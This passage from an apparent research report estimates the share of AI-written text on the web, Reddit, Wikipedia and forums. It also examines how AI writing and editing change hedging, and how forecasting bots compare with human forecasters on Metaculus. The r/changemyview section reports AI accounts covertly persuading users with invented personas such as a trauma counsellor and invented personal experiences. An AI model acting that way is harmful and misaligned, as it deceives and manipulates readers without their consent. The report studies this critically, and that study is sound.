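The narrow interval around 24% does not cover every way the estimate could be wrong. The denominator of the correction formula, sensitivity minus the false positive rate, measures how well a detector tells AI text from human text. In the fitted model, this difference was between −0.06 and 0.04 for Binoculars, depending on the kind of page. Binoculars flagged human and AI-written pages at almost the same rate, so the result depends almost entirely on Open Pangram, whose sensitivity was estimated from test collections rather than from the web. The true share could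 be higher if newer language models are harder to detect than those in the collections, or lower if they are easier. The researchers allowed for some change in sensitivity, but they acknowledge that they cannot distinguish it from a change in prevalence using their data.

They also warn that their figures don't measure AI-written text on social platforms. Many large platforms block crawlers, and the detectors scored each comment thread in the archive as one document. The 24% figure is therefore background for Reddit or LessWrong, not an estimate for either site.

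### Why Pew found less

The Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) used the same archive and the same free detector, but found signs of AI authorship or substantial AI editing on only 10% of English-language pages from July 2026. The comparable figure from Visokay and colleagues is 32.8%, for English-only pages.

The two studies agree on which kinds of domain have more AI-written text, though not on how much.

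| Domain | Bestvater and colleagues, share flagged in 2026 samples | Visokay and colleagues, corrected prevalence in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| .com | 9.4% | 29.5% |
| .org | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| .edu | 1.0% | 6.1% |
| .gov | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Pew reported the share of pages flagged as AI-written without correcting for the detector's errors. According to Pew Research Center's methodology, the detector flagged around 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. If it caught 72% of AI-written pages, roughly the rate Visokay and colleagues measured on one English test collection, the correction raises Pew's figure from 10% to about 13%, which leaves most of the gap.

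The threshold probably explains more of the difference. Open Pangram gives each text a score from 0 to 1, and Pew counted a page as showing AI involvement if it scored at least 0.2, a level chosen to match the results of Pangram's commercial detector. Pew's setting flagged about 1% of old pages, while Visokay and colleagues' setting flagged 4.5% of old English-only pages, so Pew's was apparently stricter and would also have missed more AI-written text. If 32.8% of pages were really AI-written, Pew's setting would have to have caught only 28% of them to produce the 10% estimate. The two studies also counted different pages. Visokay and colleagues dropped pages with little text, where they would expect less AI writing, while Pew's methodology lists no minimum length.

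Pew's 10% is probably close to a minimum, because false alarms account for only about one percentage point of it and Pew did not adjust for AI-written pages that it missed. The corrected estimate is meant to include those pages, but it depends on a sensitivity that nobody has measured on the live web. These studies don't provide a reliable single figure for English pages, though both are consistent with a range of a tenth to a third.

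Both figures cover all the pages in a snapshot, including those written long before ChatGPT. Among pages published since its release, Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI authorship on 35%. They could date only the 10% to 15% of pages whose code contained a publication date, and those pages may not be typical. Visokay and colleagues cite two other studies of new material. Dolezal and colleagues found that about 35% of newly archived English-language pages were AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025, and the marketing firm Graphite classed nearly half of new English articles as mainly AI-generated.

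Graphite also found that the AI-written share of new articles levelled off between early 2025 and early 2026, while Visokay and colleagues found prevalence across the whole archive rising faster in the same period. Both findings can be true for a while, because if half of new pages are AI-written, the overall share keeps climbing as new pages replace old ones. But the climb would speed up only if people published more new pages or rewrote more old ones with AI, so part of the disagreement may come from the different samples and detectors.

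The same distinction applies to forums. Someone reading this week's posts needs to know the share of new posts that are AI-written. A developer who downloads a forum's entire archive also gets years of human writing, so the AI-written share will be much lower.

### Reddit

La Cava and colleagues studied Reddit comments from 2022 to 2024, about 9 million of which were long enough to score. They used Fast-DetectGPT, which, like Binoculars, scores a text by how predictable it is to a language model.

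Researchers compared five kinds of subreddit and found the least machine-generated text on discussion boards, a group that included r/changemyview. The highest monthly share on any of these boards was 1.28%, on r/politics in September 2023. Boards where people look for information had more, with r/askscience peaking at 6.33% in July 2023. The researchers think that people who join a debate want to express their own views, while a chatbot makes it easy to post a helpful-looking answer to a question.

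The 1.28% is the share of comments flagged at a very strict detector setting, so missed AI-written comments and false positives could both matter. If the setting caught only 30% of AI-written comments, prevalence would be 3.9% with a false positive rate of 0.1%, and 1.0% with a false positive rate of 1%. The ranking of boards could also partly reflect writing style, since factual answers may be more predictable than arguments even when people write them.

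r/teenagers gives a reason to take this seriously. It had the highest peak of all, 8.46% in February 2023, and the authors describe its share as consistently high across all the periods they analysed. They interpret this as early adoption by young people. But their data begin eleven months before ChatGPT, and if the share was already high then, most of those flags must have been false alarms.

Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, avoided this problem but answered a narrower question. They compared boards where people ask for practical advice, such as r/legaladvice and r/techsupport, with hobby boards such as r/knitting. They measured the change in each board's average detector score from 2021–22 to 2024–25, rather than flagging individual texts. If a detector always scores one board's members too high, the error affects both periods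 and cancels out.

The average score of posts fell by 0.102 on the advice boards and by 0.155 on the hobby boards, so the advice boards became more machine-like by 0.053 relative to the hobby boards. To convert that difference into a share of posts, the researchers had four language models write posts for the titles of real posts. Posts by OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 2.48 higher on average than human posts. Dividing 0.053 by 2.48 gives 0.021, so the share of AI-written posts grew about 2.1 percentage points more on the advice boards than on the hobby boards. The same calculation with the model whose posts were hardest to detect gives 3.4 points.

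Ibrahim and Zaki also scored 223,775 comments and found no faster rise in AI-written comments on the advice boards than on the other boards. The difference measured with the detector Binoculars was −0.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −3.0 to +2.2. Many of the comments could still be AI-written, because a ten-point rise on both kinds of board would also give a difference of zero. Both detectors also had trouble recognising comments by two of the four language models, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-5.2. The researchers say they cannot tell what share of Reddit is AI-written.

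One of the study's smaller groups, six boards for curious questions including r/AskHistorians and r/askscience, is closer to the communities in this report. The share of AI-written posts there grew by an estimated 5.0 to 7.9 percentage points more than on hobby boards, and the share of AI-written comments by 1.6 to 2.5 points more according to Binoculars. These estimates are rough because the group has only six boards. They are also averages, so r/AskHistorians, where moderators remove a lot of content, could be quite different from the others.

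The most recent figures come from Pangram, which sells AI detectors and so has an interest in the subject. Its browser extension scans posts as people scroll, and users can choose to share the results. The marketing news site PPC Land reported that the shared results covered 1,002,627 distinct posts from five platforms. According to The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop*, between April and June 2026 Pangram classed 3% of Reddit posts of 50 to 250 words and 13% of longer ones as fully AI-generated. Pangram classed 98% of replies as human-written.

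Pangram claims a false positive rate of about one in 10,000. If that holds on Reddit, even the 3% contains very few false alarms. Visokay and colleagues provide some outside support, since Pangram 4 flagged only two of their 20,100 old web pages, also about one in 10,000. But they tested a newer version of the detector on web pages, not Reddit posts, and Pangram gave them free credits, though they say it had no influence on their decisions. If the false positive rate on short Reddit posts were 2.5%, the 3% would correspond to a prevalence of only 0.7%, as in the table above. The false positive rate affects the 13% much less. With a sensitivity of 70%, the 13% corresponds to a prevalence of 17% if the false positive rate is 1% and 16% if it is 2.5%.

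The people who installed the extension may not see a typical sample of Reddit posts. In 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*, Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, argued that the results are a lower bound because the extension's users dislike AI writing and tend to mute people who post it. That is plausible, but people might equally install a detector because their feeds are full of suspicious posts. The data also leave out posts that moderators removed before any of these users saw them.

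The 2023 and 2026 figures come from different kinds of samples, so they don't show that AI-written text on Reddit has grown tenfold. La Cava and colleagues studied long comments from selected boards, while Pangram's 13% is for long posts from whichever boards its users visited. The 98% figure for replies is more comparable with the 2023 figure, and it suggests that most Reddit conversation in 2026 was still between people.

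### Wikipedia and Stack Exchange

In 2024, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff ran two detectors, Binoculars and the commercial GPTZero, on newly created Wikipedia articles. They set each detector to flag 1% of articles from before GPT-3.5, the generation of models behind the first ChatGPT. At that setting, the detectors flagged over 5% of new English articles. Allowing for false positives, a flagged share of 5% would mean that about 4% of the articles were AI-written if the detectors caught every AI-written article, or almost 6% if they caught 70% of them. This is better evidence than most flagged shares because the false positive rate came from older Wikipedia articles rather than another kind of writing.

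That figure is now two years old, however, and covers only new articles. Most of Wikipedia's text predates ChatGPT, so the AI-written share of the whole encyclopedia in 2024 must have been far lower, unless editors had also added a great deal of AI-written text to existing articles. The newer web estimates do not update the figure for Wikipedia. The study by Visokay and colleagues includes Wikimedia in its top tier, but the tier's 11.6% is an average that also covers sites such as Wix and WordPress.org, which have very different rules about what anyone may publish.

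Research on Stack Exchange has paid more attention to how many people stopped posting than to how much of the text is AI-written. Ibrahim and Zaki list two estimates, 25% and 14%, of how much activity fell after ChatGPT on Stack Overflow, the network's large programming site. An earlier version of the study that found 14% had reported only 2.6%. Ibrahim and Zaki doubt that such figures isolate the effect of ChatGPT. They ran their own Reddit analysis at 66 earlier dates, when ChatGPT could have had no effect, and found that activity on some kinds of board was already diverging at rates as large as the published estimates. For example, posts on boards for curious questions had been falling by about 18% a year relative to hobby boards long before 2022.

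A fall in activity can change the share of posts that are AI-written, though it doesn't show who wrote the remaining posts. If people write 100 answers a day and models write 5, the AI-written share is 4.8%. If people then write a quarter fewer answers and models still write 5, the share rises to 6.3%. This effect was probably small on Reddit's advice boards in the first six months after ChatGPT's release, because Ibrahim and Zaki could rule out a fall in posts of more than 3.4% relative to hobby boards.

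### LessWrong and the forecasting platforms

None of these studies gives a figure for LessWrong, Metaculus, GJ Open or Manifold. Their results suggest where on those sites AI-written text is likely to be more common, but not how much there is.

On four of the five platforms in Pangram's data, long posts were more often AI-generated than short ones, and on Reddit, standalone posts were more often AI-generated than replies. If LessWrong follows the same pattern, its essays are more likely to be AI-written than its comments. But the AI-generated share differed greatly between platforms, even for texts of similar length. Pangram classed 41% of long posts on LinkedIn as AI-generated, but only about 10% of those on Substack, a newsletter platform. LessWrong essays look more like Substack posts than LinkedIn posts, but that similarity is not enough to conclude that about 10% of them are AI-generated.

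The AI-written share may also be much lower among LessWrong's published posts than among submissions, because moderators screen newcomers' first submissions. Suppose that 30 of 100 submissions are AI-written, and moderators reject 25 of those and nothing else. Only 5 of the 75 published posts, or 7%, are then AI-written. Moderators would be spending much of their time on AI-written text, but an estimate based on published posts could not show this.

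Many forecasts on forecasting platforms have no text to test, and many comments are probably shorter than the 50 words Open Pangram needs. A site can count its declared bots from their labels, but it can't count the forecasts that people take from chatbots. The share of AI-written comments on Metaculus could therefore be close to zero even if models supplied many of the forecasts.

LessWrong would be easier to measure. Researchers could use its posts from before 2022 to estimate a detector's false positive rate on its style of prose, as the old snapshots did for the web. A detector may wrongly flag essays full of careful qualifications more or less often than ordinary web pages. To measure sensitivity, researchers could have several current models write posts on the topics of real ones, as Ibrahim and Zaki did for Reddit. AI-edited drafts would need a separate test because detectors vary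 widely in how often they flag them. In a test collection of texts that people had written with a model, Open Pangram flagged 94% and Binoculars 34%.

The size of the site would still limit precision. If a detector with 70% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate flags 3% of 500 posts, the estimated prevalence is 2.9%, plus or minus about 2.2 percentage points from chance alone, so the true share could be under 1% or around 5%. With 5,000 posts the margin falls to 0.7 points, but a small forum might need years to collect that many, and the share could change a lot in that time.

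## What AI-written text does to the evidence in a post

A reader who doesn't know how many of a forum's posts are AI-written still has to decide how much to believe each one. An AI-written post can mislead her by making false claims, by using "I'm sure" and "I think" with little relation to which claims are true, or by reporting an experience nobody had. A post can have one of these problems without the others. For example, a model may make up the childhood memory that opens a post, while every other claim in it is correct.

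### How a hedge carries information

Phrases such as "I'm sure" and "I think" are useful only if claims that follow "I'm sure" turn out true more often than claims that follow "I think". In an invented forum, members use each phrase for half their claims, and they are right 90% of the time when sure and 60% of the time when hedging. Language models then start to write a quarter of the posts, without labels. They also use each phrase half the time, but they are right 75% of the time with either. The share of "I'm sure" claims that are true falls from 90% to 86.25% (0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 75%).

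| Invented example | People only | A quarter from models with uninformative hedges | A quarter from models with better hedges |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm sure" | 90% true | 86.25% true | 91.25% true |
| "I think" | 60% true | 63.75% true | 58.75% true |
| Gap | 30 points | 22.5 points | 32.5 points |
| All claims | 75% true | 75% true | 75% true |

Average accuracy stays at 75%, so someone who checked only the share of true claims would find nothing wrong. But readers have become worse at telling strong claims from weak ones. As long as people and models hedge equally often,

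gap = (1 − a) × human gap + a × model gap

where a is the share of claims that models write. The damage therefore depends on prevalence. With uninformative model hedges, the gap would be 29.1 points if a were 3% and 26.1 if it were 13%, the shares of shorter and longer Reddit posts that Pangram classed as fully AI-generated in 2026.

The reader's loss is proportionally larger than the change in the gap. On the all-human forum, a reader who turns the two phrases into forecasts of 0.9 and 0.6 has an expected Brier score of 0.165. If she ignored the wording and always forecast 0.75, it would be 0.1875. Once models write a quarter of the posts, her best expected score is about 0.175. The benefit of paying attention to hedges has fallen by 44%, because it is proportional to the square of the gap. Labels would prevent this, since she could still treat a person's "I'm sure" as 90%.

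The last column of the table shows the opposite case, in which the models are right 95% of the time when sure and 55% when hedging, so their posts make the forum's hedges more informative. Developers can realistically aim for this. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) released a collection of hedging expressions that people had scored for confidence, and a small program that converts hedges into such scores. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes how to train models to choose hedges that fit their confidence, using a scale based on what people take 35 common expressions to mean, from "impossible" to "definite".

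A model that always used "probably" for the same range of probabilities would be easier to interpret than many writers who each mean something different by it. But one method estimates a model's confidence from how consistently it answers the same question, so a model that gives the same wrong answer every time would still sound sure.

### Whether models hedge when they are wrong

Most studies suggest that models hedge too little by default. In a review of earlier work, *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reports that Ulmer and colleagues found models prioritized helpfulness and decisiveness over expressing uncertainty. Eikema and colleagues found that models used hedging words inconsistently, although further training helped. In a 2023 study, Harsha and colleagues asked models how confident they were in their explanations. Their stated confidence averaged 94%, whether the explanations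 were good or bad.

Forum readers usually see hedges that a model added without being asked to, and Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested these directly in *Wrong with Confidence*. They asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and in one missing a key detail. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Two raters marked each answer as right or wrong and coded how certain it sounded.

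Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged answers 40.2%, so the models' hedges carried some information, unlike those in the invented example. But the models hedged only about one answer in six, and 75.3% of their wrong answers had no hedge. If you picked one right and one wrong answer at random, the wrong one would sound less certain only 56% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% by chance. Knowing whether an answer was hedged would improve a reader's expected Brier score by about 3%, compared with 12% on the invented all-human forum.

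The hedges were least useful when the question was incomplete. Judging from the figures, unhedged answers to complete questions were right about 65% of the time and hedged ones 36%. When a detail was missing, accuracy fell to about 51% for unhedged answers and stayed at 36% for hedged ones. The models asked for clarification or declined to answer on a third of the incomplete questions. On the rest they guessed, and in under 6% of those answers they stated what they had assumed or noted that something was missing. People often leave out details when they ask for help on a forum, so someone who pastes such a question into a chatbot may post a guess with no sign that it is one.

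These results don't settle whether models make a forum's hedges better or worse. Sadi and colleagues tested no proprietary models, used the lowest available reasoning settings and told the models to be concise, which may have discouraged hedging. They also classed words such as "likely" as an intermediate level rather than as hedges. Most importantly, they didn't compare the models with human writers. The 90% and 60% in the example are invented, and the real figures for LessWrong or r/AskHistorians could be closer together.

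If models do hedge less than people, they mainly make confident claims less reliable. Suppose the models in the invented forum were still right 75% of the time but wrote "I'm sure" for nine claims in ten. Confident claims would then be true 84% of the time instead of 90%, while hedged claims would barely change, at 61%. Readers would have reason to discount a stranger's confidence but could still interpret her doubts as they did before.

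The same experiment offers some evidence about false claims. The models got 39% of the complete questions wrong, but many of those questions came from a test designed to trip models up, and 14 referred to answer options that the models never saw. A model could also be wrong a third of the time on some subject and still do better than the average person who answers questions about it. To show that AI-written posts contain more falsehoods than human ones, researchers would have to check both on the same forum and the same topics.

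### What AI editing does to qualifiers

When someone writes a draft and has a model edit it, the hedges in the draft are the writer's own. LessWrong's moderators worried that the model would change the hedging by adding qualifiers. Whether it does depends largely on what the author asks for.

Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, gave 12 models 77 paragraphs from computer science papers that predate ChatGPT. They counted the qualifications that nothing in the original paragraph supported. When the prompt asked only for polishing, none of the models added more of these than the authors' own text contained. Models still softened between 3% and 11% of claims under three polishing prompts.

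The results were very different when the prompt asked for a paragraph that would hold up under peer review. GPT-6 Astra, the newest OpenAI model tested, added 1.30 unsupported qualifications per 100 words to paragraphs analysing results, compared with 0.04 in the originals. Across all paragraphs, it softened 38% of the authors' claims and retracted 8%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 softened 12% and retracted almost none. A request for a scientifically accurate paragraph, with no mention of reviewers, brought Astra to about 80% of the same level. A LessWrong author who asks a model to catch any overclaiming is making much the same request.

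Some of this caution was justified. Two PhD students read the full papers and judged the changes Astra made when prompted to address a reviewer's likely concerns. They agreed that 18 of the changes were retractions, and in no case did both think the paper supported the retracted claim. But of the 60 added qualifications they checked, from Astra and two other models, both judged 36 redundant, 16 warranted and 3 wrong.

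When a model removes overclaims, the confident statements that remain are more likely to be true, so confidence becomes more informative. Redundant caveats make confidence less informative, because readers can no longer use a caveat to find the weak point in an argument. Four other PhD students compared Astra's cautious rewrites with its polished ones and rated the authors as less certain in the cautious ones (3.38 against 4.35 on a five-point scale), though they still answered every question about the content correctly. The group was very small, and all four were computer scientists reading computer science.

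Models can also remove a writer's doubt. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three models revise 86 student essays written in 2021 about self-driving cars. One student had concluded that the perks did not outweigh the cons and that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". A Claude Haiku model, asked only to correct the grammar, deleted "perhaps". It also reversed the comparison to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, but kept the conclusion that America was not ready. The researchers chose this example as an illustration and did not count how often models deleted hedges.

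Clinicians seem to think that text a model drafts from scratch has too few hedges. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) compared AI drafts of medical notes with the versions clinicians approved. In the passages they replaced, clinicians removed 6,990 hedges and added 10,381. The drafts may have sounded more certain than the clinicians were, or the clinicians may have added caveats to protect themselves. In 84% of the replaced passages, neither the draft nor the replacement contained a hedge.

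So the moderators were right that editing can change how sure a text sounds, but it does not always make the text more cautious, and a light polish mostly leaves the qualifiers unchanged. They disagreed with Neel Nanda about whether careful authors notice such changes, which none of these experiments measured.

One author's experience may be relevant here, though it is a single case. In the discussion of LessWrong's 2026 policy, they defended dictating drafts and having Claude clean them up, a method like Nanda's. They were two-thirds of the way through a long series and hadn't noticed Claude adding or leaving out points. In a later update, they said they had reread the drafts, found them "basically useless" and begun rewriting everything by hand.

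They mostly blamed themselves, saying that their dictation had not explained difficult ideas in enough detail and that the drafts had seemed clear to them only because they already understood the subject. The case shows an author misjudging a draft that a model had helped to write, as authors who work alone also do, but it does not show that Claude changed what the author meant.

### Whether opinions converge

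Even when each post is reasonable, a discussion can lose variety if many people use the same few models. In another part of their study, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use GPT-4o mini however they liked. Among the 27 who used it to write much of the essay, the share who took a neutral position was 68.9% higher than in the control group, which had no model. The other 28, who used it lightly or not at all, wrote essays similar to the control group's.

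The researchers randomly assigned access to the model, but participants chose how much to use it. Someone with no strong opinion about money might be more willing to let a model write the essay and would have written a neutral one without it, so the model may have caused only part of the difference. Heavy users noticed that their essays sounded less like them, but they were about as satisfied as people who wrote alone.

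The essays about self-driving cars allow a better comparison because students and models revised the same drafts using the same expert feedback. The researchers converted each essay into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. The students' revisions moved the essays a short way in many directions, while the models' revisions moved them further and mostly in the same direction, even when the models were asked for minimal edits. The researchers describe this as a shift towards support for self-driving cars.

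However, embeddings reflect style as well as opinion, and the models changed style a great deal. Under the minimal-edit instruction they cut pronouns by 31% to 56%, and in general they used statistics and logic where students had drawn on personal experience. Some of the shared movement in the embeddings may therefore reflect a loss of personal voice rather than a change of opinion. That loss also matters for a forum, because a poster's account of what they saw or tried is often the part that nobody else could have written.

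A single bot can have the opposite effect. Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, found that a bot increased the variety of arguments even when people knew it was an AI. The two findings are compatible because a bot can add an argument that nobody in the thread has made, while a model that rewrites everyone's posts can remove arguments that were already there. Agreement among members is therefore weaker evidence than it looks when the same model improved their drafts, as it is among forecasters who rely on one model.

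### What votes reward

Defenders of the quality view expect voters to push bad posts down. La Cava and colleagues compared votes on comments their detector had flagged as machine-generated with votes on human comments. They looked at 102 cases, each covering one subreddit in one month, with at least 50 comments of each kind. In 76 cases they found no consistent difference. In 25 of the other 26, the flagged comments received higher scores. The exception was r/worldnews in June 2023.

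The advantage was moderate. On a relationship-advice board, which accounted for ten of the cases, the average effect size was 0.28. This means that in a random pair with one comment of each kind, the flagged comment would be 28 percentage points more likely to have the higher score than the lower one.

Some of the 25 cases are weak evidence about chatbots. Seven came from r/teenagers, starting in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT, and the researchers found that many of the flagged comments there were repetitive and had no punctuation. Flagged comments were also longer than the others (on the support and advice boards, they averaged 339 words against 265), and readers may simply reward length. The researchers matched comments only by subreddit and month, and they acknowledge that a better comparison would also account for topic and the author's popularity.

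These results suggest that voters on large subreddits weren't reliably voting down AI-written comments, but they don't show that the comments were better or that readers preferred them because a model wrote them. The quality view would predict this lack of a reliable penalty if the comments were as good as the human ones. Votes can't establish whether they were, because someone who has just asked for relationship advice is in a poor position to know if the answer is correct. LessWrong's voters may be more demanding, but they too would have to spot an unsupported "I'm sure" in a fluent post.

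### The r/changemyview experiment

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich ran accounts on r/changemyview that posted AI-written arguments without disclosing it. Reddit later let the moderators release the comments, so readers learned exactly which ones models had written. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed the archive of 1,532 comments from 33 accounts.

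For each post, the researchers' system generated sixteen possible replies. A language model compared them in a tournament, and the system posted the winner after a random delay. There were three types of reply. Generic replies used only the post. Personalised replies also used the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from their posting history. The third type came from a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained on comments that earned deltas for changing someone's view.

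The researchers wanted to know how persuasive such comments would be. In a note quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), they said disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that they had checked every comment for harm. They admitted breaking the subreddit's rule against AI-generated comments, but thought the importance of the subject justified it. Publicly reported totals ranged from 6 to 12 deltas per account. These totals alone show that the comments sometimes persuaded people, but not that they did so more often than human replies to the same posts would have.

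The researchers told the moderators about the study in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators informed the community on 26 April. Users learned that the accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The moderators complained to the university. Its ethics commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning but declined to block publication, calling the risks minimal and the insights important. Reddit then threatened legal action. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the university said the results would not be published. The objection was that the researchers had deceived people without their consent, and the results were withheld without anyone having to find an error in them.

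Later experiments provide sounder evidence about persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four preregistered studies in which every participant consented. The researchers randomly assigned people to talk with an AI or a human persuader, without telling them which, and the AI was more persuasive. These results are a reason to be careful about treating deltas as a sign of quality, including when developers use them as training labels, because a persuasive argument may still be wrong.

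The experiment shows that AI-written comments could circulate for months in a forum devoted to close argument without the moderators exposing the operation. It is weaker evidence that nobody could have noticed, because some readers may have had suspicions they never reported. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* also noted that Reddit's spam filters eventually shadowbanned 21 of the 34 accounts the researchers had created, which hid those accounts' posts from other users. And since each comment was chosen over fifteen alternatives, it was probably more convincing than an answer pasted from a chatbot.

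Of the harms considered here, invented experience has the most direct evidence, which comes from this archive. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 657 of the comments, or 43%, claimed a personal identity in the first person, and that 65% appealed to personal experience. All of these claims were invented. However, the Zurich team had built its system to persuade and told the models not to prioritise ethical considerations. The archive therefore shows that models can invent experiences on a real forum, but not how often they do so when an ordinary user asks for help with a comment. The evidence on hedges is less direct because it comes from quiz questions and edited papers instead of forum posts, and the evidence on false claims includes no comparison with human posts.

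Distrusting personal stories would not have protected readers on r/changemyview, because human commenters relied on experience more than the bots did and cited outside sources less. Sara Gilbert, who directs a research lab on online communities at Cornell University, asked whether people there would still trust that they weren't talking to bots. If one in five commenters who claim to be trauma counsellors is a bot, and readers can't tell which, they have reason to doubt the four real counsellors too.

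## What bots do to crowd forecasts

Unlike the bots on r/changemyview, which passed as people, bots on Metaculus have registered accounts, their own tournaments and public scores, so anyone can check how accurate their forecasts are. By 2026 the best of them forecast about as well as skilled people on questions that resolve within a few months. But a crowd is accurate partly because its members make different mistakes, so adding accurate bots doesn't necessarily improve its forecast.

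### How a bot tournament works

Metaculus launched its first bot tournament in July 2024, with $30,000 in prizes. Anyone could read the questions, but only bot accounts could forecast on them. Under the published rules, five to ten yes/no questions opened each day, each for 24 hours, with 250 to 500 planned in total. A bot collected each question through the site's programming interface and sent back a probability. Its builder could improve the program during the season, but could not adjust the bot's answer to an open question after seeing it.

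Metaculus hid the Community Prediction during those 24 hours to stop bots from copying it. It scored only the forecast in place when the question closed, so a bot could answer once and never update. On ordinary questions, users have to keep their forecasts up to date because their scores cover the whole time the question is open.

A forecast was valid only if the bot also posted its reasons in a private note, which Metaculus made public when the question closed. Metaculus did not score these notes.

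By 2026 the format was faster. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the spring tournament, in which a new question opened every two hours, day and night, and closed after 90 minutes. The 173 bots faced 297 questions that Metaculus could score, including numeric and multiple-choice ones. Ten Pro Forecasters, whom Metaculus selects for their track records and clear explanations of their reasoning, answered 99 of the same questions. The Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it among themselves. The bots couldn't see the Pros' forecasts.

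To compare the bots with the Pros, Metaculus ranked the bots on questions the Pros had not answered. It then combined the forecasts of the top ten bots, using the median for yes/no questions, and did the same for the ten Pros. Choosing the bots on separate questions matters because, with 173 entrants, a few would score very well on any 99 questions by luck.

### The gap with professional forecasters

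Metaculus compares the two teams with a head-to-head score. For each yes/no question,

score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability)

where both probabilities are the ones given to the outcome that occurred. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better. If the bots give an event 60% and the Pros give it 80%, the bots score −29 if it happens and +69 if it doesn't. If the true chance is 80%, they lose about 9 points on average.

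| Tournament | Bot team's average score against the Pros | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

To illustrate the scale, suppose the Pros and the bots forecast coin tosses. The Pros correctly give 50% every time, while the bots are off by the same amount each time, in a random direction. Bots that give either 21% or 79% would average about −20, and bots that give either 42% or 58% would average close to −1.25.

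The Q4 2024 result was not statistically significant, but this is weak evidence that the bots had nearly caught up, because a test on about a hundred questions can easily miss a real difference. The bots also did worse in the next two tournaments, and Metaculus points out that their true score could have been around −15 in all four.

A single question can change these results a lot. Partway through the first tournament, one of Metaculus' own bots ranked 40th among the bots but first against the Pros. It had lost 383 points by giving a nominee a 1% chance of winning a music award that the nominee went on to win. The Pros had not forecast on that question, so the loss didn't affect the bot's ranking against them. Metaculus concluded that forecasting tournaments contain far more noise than most people, including its own staff, would expect.

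The improvement in spring 2026 is much harder to attribute to noise, since its interval does not overlap with the previous one. The teams may still not be equal, because the data are consistent with a Pro lead of almost five points. The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots often won by larger margins. The bots trailed on yes/no questions (−2.5) and led on numeric ones (+3.5), though few questions were numeric. Nine of the ten Pros individually outscored every bot.

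Better language models account for only part of the bots' progress. Metaculus runs its own bots, which search the news once and give a model a standard prompt. One of them came first in Q1 2025 and another came second in Q2 2025, but the best came 18th in spring 2026. Other builders had learned to get more out of the same models, for example by searching repeatedly and combining many answers. In the fall 2025 tournament, the top five bots of this kind beat a simple bot by 5 to 11 points per question, which Metaculus (2026) equates to about nine months of progress in the underlying models.

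### An AI wins the Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is the site's most popular tournament for people, and bots can enter but not win prizes. In August 2025, Metaculus users who forecast the result expected the best bot in that summer's Cup to reach about 57% of the top five participants' score (Metaculus, 2025).

A year later, AIs took first, second and fifth place in the Cup that ended on 5 September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Jeffrey Liang, a self-described polymath from Texas, built the winning bot in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. It beat entries from four startups that had together raised more than $15 million.

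The Cup's entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and its questions resolve within about four months. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches. The Cup also doesn't isolate bots from the crowd, as the bot tournaments do. Once the Community Prediction appears, a bot can start from it. The bot must still improve on the crowd to win, but a win doesn't show how well it would have done alone.

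But other evidence points the same way. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems' scores on its ForecastBench benchmark were statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Two months earlier, Metaculus had written that its Pros had won every comparison so far. It distrusted most claims of parity because they came from tests on questions that had already resolved, whose answers can leak into a model's training data or search results. That objection doesn't apply to the spring tournament or the Cup, because the bots made their forecasts before anyone knew the answers.

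These results cover ordinary questions about whether something will happen soon. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AIs did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. The experts consulted for Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* thought AIs were still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions.

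### Whether bots count in the crowd

Bots also forecast outside their own tournaments. To rank major AI models, Metaculus runs them on most of its open questions, and bots can enter the Cup and the Market Pulse tournament, where they can win prizes. But according to the FAQ, Metaculus leaves bots out of the Community Prediction and every other combined forecast by default, and labels the exceptions "Include Bots".

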